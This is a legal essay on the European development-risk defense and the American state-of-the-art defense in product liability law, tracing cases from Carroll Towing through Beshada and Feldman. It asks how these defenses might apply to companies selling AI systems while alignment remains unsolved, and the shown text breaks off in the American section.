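# Development-Risk and State-of-the-Art Defenses, and What Liability Can Do About Safety Problems Nobody Can Solve

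## Liability, defects and what a producer could know

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for the harm the product does. In the European Union and most American states, a producer can owe damages without having been careless. The same legal systems often excuse a producer when nobody could have done better with the knowledge of the day. In Europe, the development-risk defense frees a producer who proves that the objective state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The American state-of-the-art defense covers arguments that, at the time of sale, a danger was unknowable or a safer product was not feasible.

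Companies sell AI systems although nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Whether the development-risk and state-of-the-art defenses would protect those companies, and what liability could achieve if the defenses failed, depends on some older legal ideas.

### Negligence and the price of care

Under negligence law, a party is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody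 was aboard to notice the leak.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Learned Hand (1947), a federal appeals judge, considered whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. Under his test, the owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the injury (L). Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

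He put no figures into the formula, so these are invented. Suppose that on a windy day an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost $500,000, so P times L is $500. If a watchman would prevent the accident and costs $200, the owner owes that care and must pay the $500,000 if the barge sinks without one. If the watchman costs $800, the owner may leave the barge unattended, and the loss stays with whoever suffers it.

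The calculation assumes that the precaution works. A watchman who only halves the chance of an accident saves $250 on average, so the owner need not pay more than that to hire him. A watchman who makes no difference saves nothing and isn't worth hiring at any wage. So where no precaution works, a person who takes none is not negligent, however large P times L is. The owner could always choose not to sail at all, and Hand's test might require that if L were large enough. But Hand took the barge's presence in the harbor for granted and weighed only how the owner looked after it.

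### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Its classic American text for products is Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1965. Courts could choose whether to adopt it, and most did. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter from a law school casebook, reprints the rule, under which a commercial seller is liable for physical harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even though he "has exercised all possible care". The European Union's current text is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Under it, an injured person has to prove the defect,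 the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

Even under strict liability, a producer is liable only if the product is defective, so someone who cuts a finger on a good kitchen knife has no claim. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the same definition applies to everything from toasters to software.

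American law divides the idea up. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which replaced Section 402A in 1998, has three categories:

- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. A reasonable alternative design is a safer version available at acceptable cost, which many American courts require the claimant to show.
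- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out has the same result.

Courts take care to separate manufacturing defects from design defects. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a nearly new Ford pickup whose rear axle had come away from its springs. He blamed a manufacturing defect, and a Texas jury awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's own specifications. Without that question, the court reasoned, the jury might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and Texas law required proof of a safer alternative for a design claim.

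The label matters because liability is strict only for some defects. Toke (1996), in *Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American Products Liability Law*, found that a draft of the new *Restatement* kept strict liability for manufacturing defects but used a reasonableness test, borrowed from negligence, for designs and warnings. Manufacturing and design defects are treated differently because a court can compare a flawed unit with the maker's plans or with the next unit off the line, but every unit shares a bad design, so the court has to weigh it against another design the maker could have chosen. The American definition of a design defect therefore depends on what was possible, even before anyone pleads a defense, while the definition of a manufacturing defect does not.

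### Three dangers that no care prevents

A careful producer can fail to prevent harm for quite different reasons, which courts used to group together under the phrase "state of the art". Spradley (1983) separated these reasons in *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, and his classification still works.

Sometimes nobody knows that a danger exists. Millions of women took the drug DES to prevent miscarriage before researchers linked it to cancer in the daughters they were carrying. Spradley describes such dangers as ones that nobody can anticipate "even statistically". They are a narrower class than unforeseeable dangers. Suppose two doctors, unaware of each other, prescribe the same patient drugs with opposite effects. The interaction is unforeseeable because no maker would expect anyone to take both, but a pharmacologist could have worked it out. An *undiscoverable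 defect* is one that no accessible scientific or technical knowledge could have revealed at the relevant time, and the European defense covers this case.

In other cases everyone knows of the danger but nobody can tell which items carry it. Suppliers of blood for transfusion once knew that some of it would give patients hepatitis but had no test to find out which. Sometimes a test exists but would destroy the product. An inspector could find trichinae, the worms that cause trichinosis, in pork only by examining the whole carcass under a microscope. Spradley saw no good reason to treat a flaw that only destructive testing reveals differently from one that no test reveals.

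Other dangers are obvious, but nobody knows how to remove them. In *Stanfield v. Medalist Industries* (Illinois, 1975), a worker lost several fingers to a boring and cutting machine that had no shield. The manufacturer argued that no such safety device was available when it sold the machine, or even by the time of the trial. Anyone could see the blade, and every machine of that model had one.

The infected blood and the unshielded machine are both *known unavoidable risks*, meaning dangers that people know to exist but cannot detect in the individual product or remove from it. The word "undiscoverable" is easy to misread here, because Spradley uses it for the blood cases to mean that no one can discover the bad units, while in European law it describes the defect itself.

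The two groups differ in what a producer can still do. A maker who knows of a danger, even one it cannot cure, can warn buyers, insure, raise the price to cover claims, or keep the product off the market. A maker who does not know of the danger cannot deliberately do any of this. The excuse in the DES case is ignorance, while in the other two it is inability. A producer who pleads inability has chosen to sell anyway. That choice may be defensible, as it is for a transfusion that saves a life, but courts can still examine it.

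The first injuries turn an unknown danger into a known one, and Spradley points out that the producer can then treat it as an ordinary cost of production.

Spradley also found that each plea tends to appear in its own kind of lawsuit. Producers plead ignorance against warning claims, since they can't warn of a danger nobody knows about. They plead undetectability against manufacturing-defect claims, and the lack of a safer version against design claims. Under the *Restatement*, this has the odd result that the maker of a product with a known but undetectable flaw faces the strictest of the three rules, while a maker whose whole product line is dangerous, because no one knows how to build it more safely, faces the rule closest to negligence.

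### Unsolved and unsolvable

"Nobody knows how to make it safe" can mean that a safety problem is unsolved (no method is known today) or unsolvable (no method can exist).

Spradley uses radar as an illustration. In 1886 a German physicist showed that radio waves bounce back from objects, and about twenty years later another German scientist demonstrated radio echoes as an aid to navigation at sea. Some twenty years after that, the tug *T. J. Hooper* left Norfolk on a disastrous voyage that led to a famous lawsuit over its lack of a radio. If the complaint had been about radar, the owner could truthfully have said that no one was able to fit it. A captain in 1880 could have said the same with more justification, because nobody then knew the principle. Yet radar was never an unsolvable problem, and Spradley doubted that any risk is unknowable forever rather than only at a certain point in time.

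Researchers disagree about whether alignment can be solved. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) holds that the problem is open but "increasingly looks solvable". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no one can generally guarantee an AI system's good behavior across open-ended conditions of use. The firmest claims of impossibility are theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out to prove that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems without error, without gaps and in a practicable time.

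These results are narrower than the word "unsolvable" suggests. A proof that no single procedure works for every system does not rule out one that works for a particular system, or substantial evidence short of certainty. Part of the *Unverifiability* argument concerns only computing time. A computer could in principle finish checking a fixed, finite system, but in the worst case this would take impracticably long. Großmann grants that such theorems describe worst cases and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. Even some of the most pessimistic writers do not claim impossibility. *The Control Problem*, a post that asks whether the problem is unsolvable, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, as saying he is not arguing that things are "impossible in principle".

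A court does not need to decide whether a safety problem can ever be solved, because legal questions about knowledge are tied to a date. Under the Directive, the date is when the product reached the market or was still under the manufacturer's control. Under the *Restatement*, it is the time of sale or distribution. Some American courts have preferred hindsight liability, where the relevant date is the trial and a product is judged by what people know then instead of what they could have known at sale. A producer only needs to show that no method existed on the relevant date, and proof that none will ever exist adds nothing to the defense.

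A general proof that alignment is impossible may even be irrelevant in court. If a claimant can show that a rival sold a safer system on the same day, a theorem about all possible systems does not rebut the claim. If no rival did, the producer hardly needs the theorem. Courts will therefore treat alignment as merely unsolved, whatever mathematicians eventually prove. The difference between unsolved and unsolvable does matter to anyone who hopes that liability will make companies look for a solution, because an unsolvable problem has none.

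### What liability could still do

Suppose a product costs $50 to make and has a danger no one can remove, which causes an average of $10 of harm per unit sold. Under negligence, the maker owes nothing for that harm, so the price settles near $50 and the injured bear the $10. Under strict liability with no defense for unavoidable dangers, the maker pays the $10 as a cost of production and the price moves toward $60.

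The first of three possible effects is less deployment. Buyers who valued the product at $55 stop buying, and a maker who cannot estimate the harm may hold the product back for more testing or never launch it.

Strict liability might also give manufacturers a reason to do research. Under negligence, a method that removes the danger for $4 a unit is worth nothing to the maker, but under strict liability it saves $6 on every sale. Spradley relied on this incentive when he argued that strict liability would push an industry to develop tests that did not yet exist, though he admitted that he had no data on how manufacturers respond.

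Or the maker might sell as many units as before and discover nothing, so that liability changes only who bears the loss. The $10 moves from the injured to the producer, and through prices and insurance to everyone who buys the product. Lawyers call this loss spreading, and it is a reason for strict liability even if no accidents are prevented. It works only if the producer or an insurer has enough money to pay the claims.

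## Undiscoverable defects in European law

The European rule on undiscoverable defects goes back to the drug thalidomide. In 1957 a German company began selling it as an over-the-counter sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 children in Germany were born with malformations. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) describes the development-risk defense as a reaction to this scandal, meant to limit drug makers' liability. West Germany's Medicines Act of 1976, by contrast, made drug companies liable even for dangers that the science of the day could not reveal.

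Thalidomide is a poor example of an undiscoverable defect, though. According to Izquierdo Grau, the company ran no animal or human trials before it launched the drug. If a trial would have revealed the danger, the defect was discoverable, and the defense that Europe eventually adopted does not excuse a company for failing to look.

In September 1976 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should be liable even if nobody could have regarded the product as defective on the science of the time. In 1979 the European Parliament asked for an exception for manufacturers who proved exactly that. The member states disagreed, and the last draft went back to the 1976 rule. In 1985 they compromised with Directive 85/374, in which Article 7(e) gave producers the defense and Article 15(1)(b) allowed any state to exclude it.

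In the drafts of 1976 and 1979, the question was whether a product could count as defective given the knowledge of the day. Article 7(e) instead applies to a product that was defective, and the only question is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. This follows from the European definition of a defect, which depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. A pregnant woman in 1958 was entitled to expect a sedative that would not harm her child, whatever pharmacologists then knew. A product can therefore be defective before anyone can know it, and without the defense the producer would be liable.

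### What the producer has to prove

Under the 1985 Directive, once the injured person has made out a claim, the producer must prove that the knowledge needed to discover the defect did not exist. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the producer is liable. It is difficult to prove that something was unknown to all of science, and in practice the claimant would probably produce a published study and the producer would argue that it doesn't count.

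Under the 2024 Directive, the court presumes that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, even if nobody has identified the fault. This can make it harder for a producer to plead that the fault was undiscoverable, because the producer must first work out what it was.

The defense requires that "the existence of the defect" was undiscoverable, so it does not help the producer that nobody could cure the defect. A company that knows its batteries sometimes catch fire, but can't find out why, has already discovered that the defect exists. The wording is less clear about a danger that people know of in general but cannot detect in the individual item. That was the difficulty in the Queen's Bench Division's *A v National Blood Authority and Another (No. 1)* (2001), an English case about blood infected with hepatitis C.

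The defense fails if the state of knowledge was enough to "enable" someone to discover the defect, even if nobody did. If a published test would have revealed the problem, the producer is liable even if no one ever ran it on the product. A drug company that skips available trials therefore cannot use the defense for defects those trials would have revealed.

The relevant time is when the producer put the individual product, not the product line, into circulation, so the defense can cover one packet of a drug and not another. In December 1961 William McBride, a doctor, reported in a letter to *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. If the 1985 rules had been in force, the maker might have been able to argue the defense for a packet sold in 1958, but not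 for one sold in 1962.

The hardest element is whose knowledge counts, and it led to the main European judgment on the defense.

### Commission v United Kingdom

The United Kingdom wrote the defense into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in its own words. Under section 4(1)(e), a producer escaped liability if a producer of the same kind of product could not "be expected to have discovered the defect" given the knowledge of the time. The Commission sent the British government six complaints about the Act in April 1989, and its objection to this wording was the only one left when it went to court in 1995.

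The Commission argued that the British wording had turned strict liability into negligence. A company can fairly easily show that others in its trade, taking the usual precautions, would also have missed a defect, but it is much harder to show that no one could have found it. The British government accepted that the test was objective and claimed that its Act contained the same test. It understood an objective test to be one based on the knowledge one could expect of producers of that class, whatever the particular company knew.

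In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice mostly sided with the Commission on the meaning of Article 7(e). It held that the defense depends on the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, including its most advanced level, and not on the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. The producer's actual knowledge does not matter either, because the law presumes that the producer was informed. But the court added, in the producer's favor, that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

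Suppose a furniture company uses a glue whose vapor damages the lungs. No one in the furniture trade knows this, and the company follows the trade's safety standards, which allow the glue. But a year earlier, two toxicologists studying shipyard workers described the effect in a medical journal that furniture makers don't read. The company cannot use the defense. It might have been able to under the British wording, if courts had read that wording the way the Commission feared they would.

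The judgment leaves open how well established a finding must be to count as part of the state of knowledge. If one laboratory reports that the vapor is harmful and most specialists think the experiment was botched, it is odd to count the report. But if the laboratory later turns out to be right, its report was the most advanced knowledge available at the time.

The Commission still lost. When it takes a state to court, it has to prove the infringement and cannot rely on presumptions. The judges found that the British Act put the burden of proof on the producer, as the Directive requires, and did not limit the knowledge to be considered. Section 1(1) of the Act also required British courts to interpret it in line with the Directive. No British court had yet applied the defense, so the Commission could not cite a judgment that had misinterpreted it. *Commission v UK*, a case note by the British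 Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), includes the comment that the Commission would have been wiser to wait for one.

The United Kingdom kept its wording, but the Court rejected its interpretation. Its lawyers had limited the test to what producers of a certain class could be expected to know, but the Court held that knowledge from any industrial sector counts.

### Accessible to whom?

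The judges did not define "accessible". They acknowledged that the condition would be hard to interpret and left that task to national courts, which can refer questions back to them.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General in the case (an officer of the Court who gives the judges an independent opinion), had compared a study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to treat the two as equally likely to reach a European manufacturer, so the manufacturer could still use the defense if only the Chinese study had revealed the defect.

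The example combines two obstacles, language and circulation. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation and artificial intelligence make it harder to plead ignorance today, but translation only helps with a paper that one has found. If the Manchurian journal now puts its issues online, an ordinary literature search may turn up the study, and a court would probably call it accessible. If the only copies are on a library shelf in Harbin, translation software makes no difference. The same paper could therefore be inaccessible for a product sold in 1997 and accessible for one sold today.

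Suppose that a rival furniture company has tested the glue, found the vapor, switched to another glue and told no one. The first company should keep its defense. Although the rival's result is in one sense part of the most advanced knowledge in the world, the first company has no lawful way to get it, and a trade secret hardly seems accessible to a competitor.

The answer should be different if the rival keeps selling furniture made with the old glue, since the result was obviously accessible to the rival. Its lawyers could argue that the test ignores what an individual producer knows, so a secret is not part of the objective state of knowledge. But a court is unlikely to let a producer that had found a defect plead that nobody could find it. Even if it did, the injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, which both Directives leave in place.

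Under the 2024 Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. The order would cover the rival's laboratory notes in a lawsuit against the rival, but not in a lawsuit against the first company, where nobody in the courtroom might ever learn that the defect had been found.

Many cases fall between the Manchurian journal and the trade secret, such as a talk at a small conference, a thesis that only one university holds, or a company's report to a regulator. *Commission v United Kingdom* does not explain how to classify them. A court could ask whether a determined searcher would have found the result, or whether a company of that kind would have had any reason to search there. The second test is much more favorable to producers.

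### Negligence by another name

The Commission's charge was against the British version of the defense, but critics can make it against the defense itself. A producer who proves that nobody could have discovered a defect has usually also proved that reasonable care would not have prevented the harm. The injured person would then get nothing under either negligence or strict liability with the defense. The defense therefore removes strict liability in cases where it would have made a difference.

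The recitals, the introductory statements of purpose in European legislation, use the fair apportionment of risk to justify both liability without fault and defenses against it. The 2024 Directive still describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly (European Union, 2024). The 1985 Directive also cited fair apportionment as the reason for letting producers free themselves from liability.

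Defenders of the rule can reply that its test is much stricter than reasonable care. The producer has to prove the state of science, whereas a claimant in negligence normally has to prove carelessness. Trade custom also does not set the standard, though in negligence it is at least some evidence of what was reasonable.

Negligence law and Article 7(e) also treat the cost of discovering a defect differently. Suppose a test that would have revealed the glue's vapor cost €3 million, and the expected harm from the vapor was €1 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company was not negligent to skip the test. Under Article 7(e) the company is liable, because the test existed and would have revealed the defect. The article's wording makes no exception for producers who found discovery too expensive.

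| The furniture company's situation | Negligence | Article 7(e) |
|---|---|---|
| The trade did not know, but toxicologists had published | Probably not liable | Liable |
| A test existed but cost more than the expected harm | Not liable | Liable |
| The evidence about what was knowable is evenly balanced | Not liable | Liable |
| No accessible knowledge could have revealed the vapor | Not liable | Not liable |

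The reply is right about Article 7(e) as the Court read it, and the charge is right about the last row. How many cases fall into that row, and so how strict the European defense is, depends on the word "accessible", which the Court left undefined. Tesauro's example already rests on what a European manufacturer can reasonably be expected to know. If a national judge extended that reasoning to excuse a furniture company because furniture companies don't read medical journals, the judge would be adopting the argument that the Commission called negligence.

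### The first opt-outs

Article 15(1)(b) of the 1985 Directive let each state make producers liable for undiscoverable defects despite the development-risk defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and other states only for some. Izquierdo Grau lists Spain for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals.

The partial opt-outs concern products that people swallow or that doctors put into their bodies. A drug scandal led to the defense, and several states then denied it to drug makers. This makes some sense, because a hidden danger in a medicine can injure thousands of people before anyone sees the pattern.

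In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new directive that kept the defense and abolished the opt-outs. Most respondents to its public consultation had opposed removing the defense. But national governments wanted to keep the opt-outs, and in June 2023 the Council, which represents those governments, proposed restoring them. A version of that proposal became Article 18 of the 2024 Directive.

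### Articles 11(1)(e) and 18 of the 2024 Directive

The defense is now in Article 11(1)(e), with three changes to its wording. The article refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, a word taken from the 1997 judgment. It protects any "economic operator" who could be liable, such as an importer or distributor, not only the producer. The relevant time can now be the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, as well as the moment it reached the market or went into service. A manufacturer who can still send software updates counts as being in control.

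The drafters ambiguously joined these moments with the word "or". If this let manufacturers choose the earliest date, the addition would achieve nothing. The German government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), avoids the problem by providing that, if the manufacturer kept control of the product after the sale, the relevant moment is when the product left that control. On this reading, a study published two years after the sale can defeat the defense, though it would have come too late under the 1985 Directive.

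Article 18 allows states to depart from the defense by two routes:

- A state may *maintain* existing measures that make producers liable for undiscoverable defects. It only has to notify the Commission of their text by December 9, 2026.
- A state may *introduce or amend* such measures only for specific categories of products. They must be justified by public interest objectives and go no further than necessary. The state has to notify the Commission of the proposed text, explain how it meets these conditions, and then wait six months unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner.

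The difference between the routes favors states that opted out early. Finland can keep its rule for every product, but Sweden could not now adopt the same rule, because a new measure must be limited to particular categories of products. If Finland repealed its rule, it could reinstate it only for such categories.

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Council's draft, expected the Commission's involvement to keep national rules uniform. That seems optimistic, because the Commission can give an opinion on a new measure but Article 18 gives it no veto, and existing measures don't go through the procedure.

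### Which states have used Article 18

As of October 2026 there appears to be no public list of notifications, and the deadline for existing measures is still two months away, so national drafts and laws are the best available guide. The main sources on them are two June surveys by law firms that advise businesses, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

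| State | Products without the defense under the 1985 rules | Progress toward the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | All | Official working group proposes to keep the rule |
| Luxembourg | All | No significant public steps by June 2026 |
| France | Blood products | No significant public steps by June 2026 |
| Spain | Medicines and food | No significant public steps by June 2026 |
| Germany | Medicines | Parliament passed a new act in October 2026 |

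Finland comes closest to declaring that it will use Article 18. *Tuotevastuutyöryhmän mietintö* (Päivärinne and Kaipomäki, 2026), the report of a working group at the Finnish Ministry of Justice, states that Finland would still not apply the defense and would use the Directive's option. The group was unanimous, although it included people from the main business federation, the financial industry's association and the commerce federation, whose members might have been expected to want the defense.

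The working group also proposes to extend Finnish product liability to software. Liability for undiscoverable defects in physical goods is plainly an existing Finnish measure, but the wording of Article 18 doesn't make clear whether extending it to software maintains that measure or amends it. If it is an amendment, Finland would have to justify it.

The German government's bill kept the defense. Faegre Drinker notes an exception for genetically engineered products, and the bill covers medicines in a separate section. Germany may not need Article 18 for its medicines rule, because the 2024 Directive does not affect special liability systems that existed on July 30, 1985, and the Medicines Act dates from 1976. In October, the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats, a governing party, announced that the Bundestag had passed the act. The group's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*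 highlights a change to the disclosure of evidence, not to the defense.

Hungary finished first, in December 2025. It adopted the defense but limited it for pharmaceuticals, so it too would need to rely on Article 18 or an older special system. The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts all keep the defense.

CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), another law firm's survey, describes how Finland and Sweden considered much the same arguments about the defense and reached opposite conclusions. According to the Swedish report, high-tech companies might in the worst case find it difficult to insure themselves against development risks without the defense. The Finnish working group pointed out that Finland has never had the defense, yet its insurers have not refused to cover unknown risks and small companies have not had to abandon risky fields. The group considered the evidence on innovation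 uncertain and gave more weight to consumers, whom the defense could leave without compensation for the most unexpected kinds of harm.

That is better evidence than a prediction, but it comes from one small country. Finnish companies sell much of what they make in countries that have the defense, so their insurers' willingness to cover Finnish claims doesn't show what would happen if the whole Union abolished it.

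The Swedish position is also less harsh than it looks. A national pharmaceutical insurance scheme covers more than 99% of the medicines sold in Sweden and in practice pays for development risks. A Swede injured by an unforeseeable side effect can therefore claim from the scheme, even though the manufacturer can use the defense. No such scheme covers someone injured by an undiscoverable defect in a heater.

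Both law firms warn in their surveys that these differences will encourage forum shopping, where claimants choose the country with the most favorable law. The towns of Tornio in Finland and Haparanda in Sweden face each other across a river. If two heaters with the same undiscoverable defect burned down a house in each town, and each court applied its own country's law as now proposed, the manufacturer would pay for the house in Tornio but not the one in Haparanda.

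The 1985 Directive will still apply after December 2026 to products that reached the market before then. Claims under it can begin up to ten years after a product went into circulation, so courts may still be deciding in the late 2030s what Article 7(e) means by accessible knowledge.

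## Unknowable dangers in American law

Europe wrote its rule on undiscoverable defects into a directive, but in the United States product liability is mostly state law, and the equivalent rule grew out of lawsuits, many about asbestos. In those cases, courts had to decide whether a company can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about when it sold the product.

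### Three arguments under one name

Lawyers use "state of the art" for several different arguments. Spradley counted at least six, and three of them cause most of the confusion. Suppose an electrician has a lung disease caused by asbestos insulation that a company sold in 1950. The company might argue that:

- no other insulation maker printed warnings in 1950 (industry custom);
- no safer material could stand the same heat at a bearable price (technical feasibility);
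- no scientist could have known in 1950 that the dust would harm an electrician (scientific knowability).

Industry custom is the weakest defense, because a whole industry can be careless. The owners of the tug *T. J. Hooper* lost their case over the lack of a working radio, although few tug lines supplied radios at the time.

Technical feasibility answers only design claims, since a company can print a label on a product it has no way to improve.

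A manufacturer can defend against a warning claim by arguing that the danger was scientifically unknowable, and some states also accept this argument against design claims. None of the three arguments excuses a manufacturing defect, such as a contaminant that accidentally got into some of the insulation.

### *Beshada* and the case against the defense

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos workers and the families of dead workers sued companies that had made and distributed asbestos. Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s, and the plaintiffs said the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The companies replied that no one had known, or could have known, that asbestos was dangerous. The plaintiffs asked the court to strike out this defense before any trial, so the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the companies' account was true. It unanimously struck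 out the defense anyway.

The judges started from an existing New Jersey rule. In a strict liability case, the court pretends that the company knew of the danger and asks whether it would then have been reasonable to sell the product as it did. The companies argued that a court could only pretend they knew what somebody at the time could have known. The judges answered that the pretense only serves to make knowledge irrelevant, so insulation sold without a warning in 1940 was unsafe even if nobody could have known it then.

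They also borrowed torts scholar Page Keeton's argument that if a company is liable for a danger only a genius could have discovered, it should also be liable for an equally serious danger no one could have discovered. The European defense draws a sharp line between these two kinds of danger.

A failure-to-warn claim succeeds only if the injured person would have followed the warning. New Jersey courts presume that a worker would have followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise. The *Beshada* workers could therefore argue that they would have followed a warning that, according to the companies, nobody could have written.

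The judges gave three practical reasons for their decision, and some are better than others.

One reason the judges gave for holding the companies liable was loss spreading, because companies can insure against claims and add the premium to their prices. The companies objected that nobody can price a danger nobody foresees, so premiums would rise for everyone. The judges saw some truth in this but thought higher premiums were still better than leaving the cost with the victims.

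Suppose insurers expect one new product in every 1,000 to cause $10 million of harm but can't tell which one. Ignoring their own costs, they would charge each company $10,000. Victims would be compensated, but the price of the dangerous product would rise no more than the prices of the harmless ones, so buyers would have no reason to avoid it. Liability would therefore do very little to make prices reflect danger, although the judges claimed it would do that as well as compensate victims.

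The example also assumes that insurers know the odds. John Wade, another torts scholar, asked how anyone could calculate a premium for an unknowable hazard, and whether insurance would be available at all, in a passage the California Supreme Court quoted in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Insurers in Finland have not refused to cover unknown risks, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about ordinary losses. But asbestos was not an ordinary loss, and by 1991 bankruptcy had halted the claims against three of the companies in the California case.

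The judges also expected their rule to prevent accidents. The companies said that no rule could prevent harm from an undiscoverable danger. The judges replied that what people know at a given time depends partly on how much an industry has spent on safety research, so making companies pay for harm from undiscovered hazards would encourage them to spend more on that research.

This argument holds for some dangers. The judges called a danger "knowable" if a scientist could have found it with tests available at the time. Suppose the tests of 1950 would have missed a danger, but a research program begun in 1940 would have produced one that caught it. The danger was then unknowable in 1950, and the defense would reward the industry for never starting the program. The argument fails for dangers that no realistic program could have revealed, and it is weaker when a company has no idea what it is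 looking for and so doesn't know what research to fund.

Finally, the judges wanted to spare juries from having to decide what scientists could have known in a given year. Each side would need experts to speculate about that. If the industry had spent too little on research, the experts would also have to say what would have been known if it had spent enough. The judges doubted that jurors could understand the question.

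It is hard to determine how much research companies should have done, because that requires knowing what would have happened if they had behaved differently, and there may be no good evidence about that. Determining what existing tests could have shown is simpler and seems manageable. European courts have to answer a similar question under Article 7(e).

Excluding the historical evidence also saves less trouble than it seems to, because the same evidence comes back if the claimant alleges carelessness or seeks punitive damages. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog post hostile to *Beshada*, describes a New Jersey claimant who gave up the benefit of the ruling in order to seek punitive damages. The jurors heard the evidence and found for the company. A single verdict reported by a critic proves little about juries in general.

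### What the asbestos companies knew

The *Beshada* judges never decided whether the companies' account was true, and a good deal of evidence is against it. They noted that a federal judge in Texas had attributed knowledge of the danger to the industry from the mid-1930s, though an appeals court largely overturned his ruling in 1982. Letters between asbestos executives are more direct evidence. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of Raybestos-Manhattan, told a lawyer at Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos the better, and the lawyer agreed. Both companies were defendants in *Beshada*.

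The letters refute only part of the defense. The companies argued that, until the 1960s, American doctors thought the danger was confined to workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more dust than people in places such as shipyards. An executive could have known that asbestos dust crippled mill workers without knowing that it harmed electricians.

But a danger is not unknowable when a company knows that a large dose is harmful and has not found out about smaller ones. The company could have started by examining the people who installed its insulation. Two years after *Beshada*, the same court remarked in passing that information other than scientific knowledge might have alerted the manufacturers early on.

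### New Jersey retreats

That remark comes from the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had gray teeth because of an antibiotic she took as a small child. Her father, a doctor, said he had given her Declomycin, made by Lederle, several times between 1960 and the end of 1963. Lederle argued that it had not known of the side effect when it sold the drug.

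The justices held that a drug company must warn of dangers it knows about, or should know about from information it could reasonably obtain. They reasoned that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". They did not overrule *Beshada* but limited it to its own circumstances, which has meant asbestos cases. Both decisions were unanimous, and three justices took part in both.

The retreat was only partial. The judges made the company prove that the information was not reasonably available, because the company is the expert, often does its own testing, and put the product on the market for profit. The European defense also places the burden of proof on the company.

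The judges took a broad view of what counts as knowledge. A manufacturer has to keep up with science as an expert in the field would. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients can also require it to issue a warning before any study has established the cause. A company that learns of a danger after the sale may have to tell people who already have the product.

The evidence in *Feldman* was the kind of history that the *Beshada* judges had feared, but a jury could follow the argument. One expert cited a 1956 article about tetracycline, the drug family that includes Declomycin, building up in the bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 report that 40 of 50 children given massive doses for cystic fibrosis had dark stains on their teeth. Lederle's expert replied that before 1962 the articles on discolored teeth concerned only such patients, and that nobody could be sure about permanent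 teeth until they had grown in.

Some of the evidence that Lederle knew of the danger did not depend on expert testimony. In November 1962 Lederle wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing to warn of tooth discoloration on all its tetracycline products. The FDA agreed to the warning for the other drugs but saw almost no clinical evidence about Declomycin. Lederle received complaints from eight doctors in 1963 and added the warning to Declomycin that December. The jury had found for the company, but the judges ordered a new trial because Lederle had plainly known of the danger in 1963 and had kept selling the drug without a warning.

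### Louisiana, California and Massachusetts

Samuel Halphen died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. His widow said he was exposed to Johns-Manville's asbestos products in a Texas shipyard in 1945 and later in the Air Force. She won in federal court after the judge excluded all evidence of what the company could have known. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then asked the Louisiana Supreme Court whether a company could be liable under state law for a danger it could not have known.

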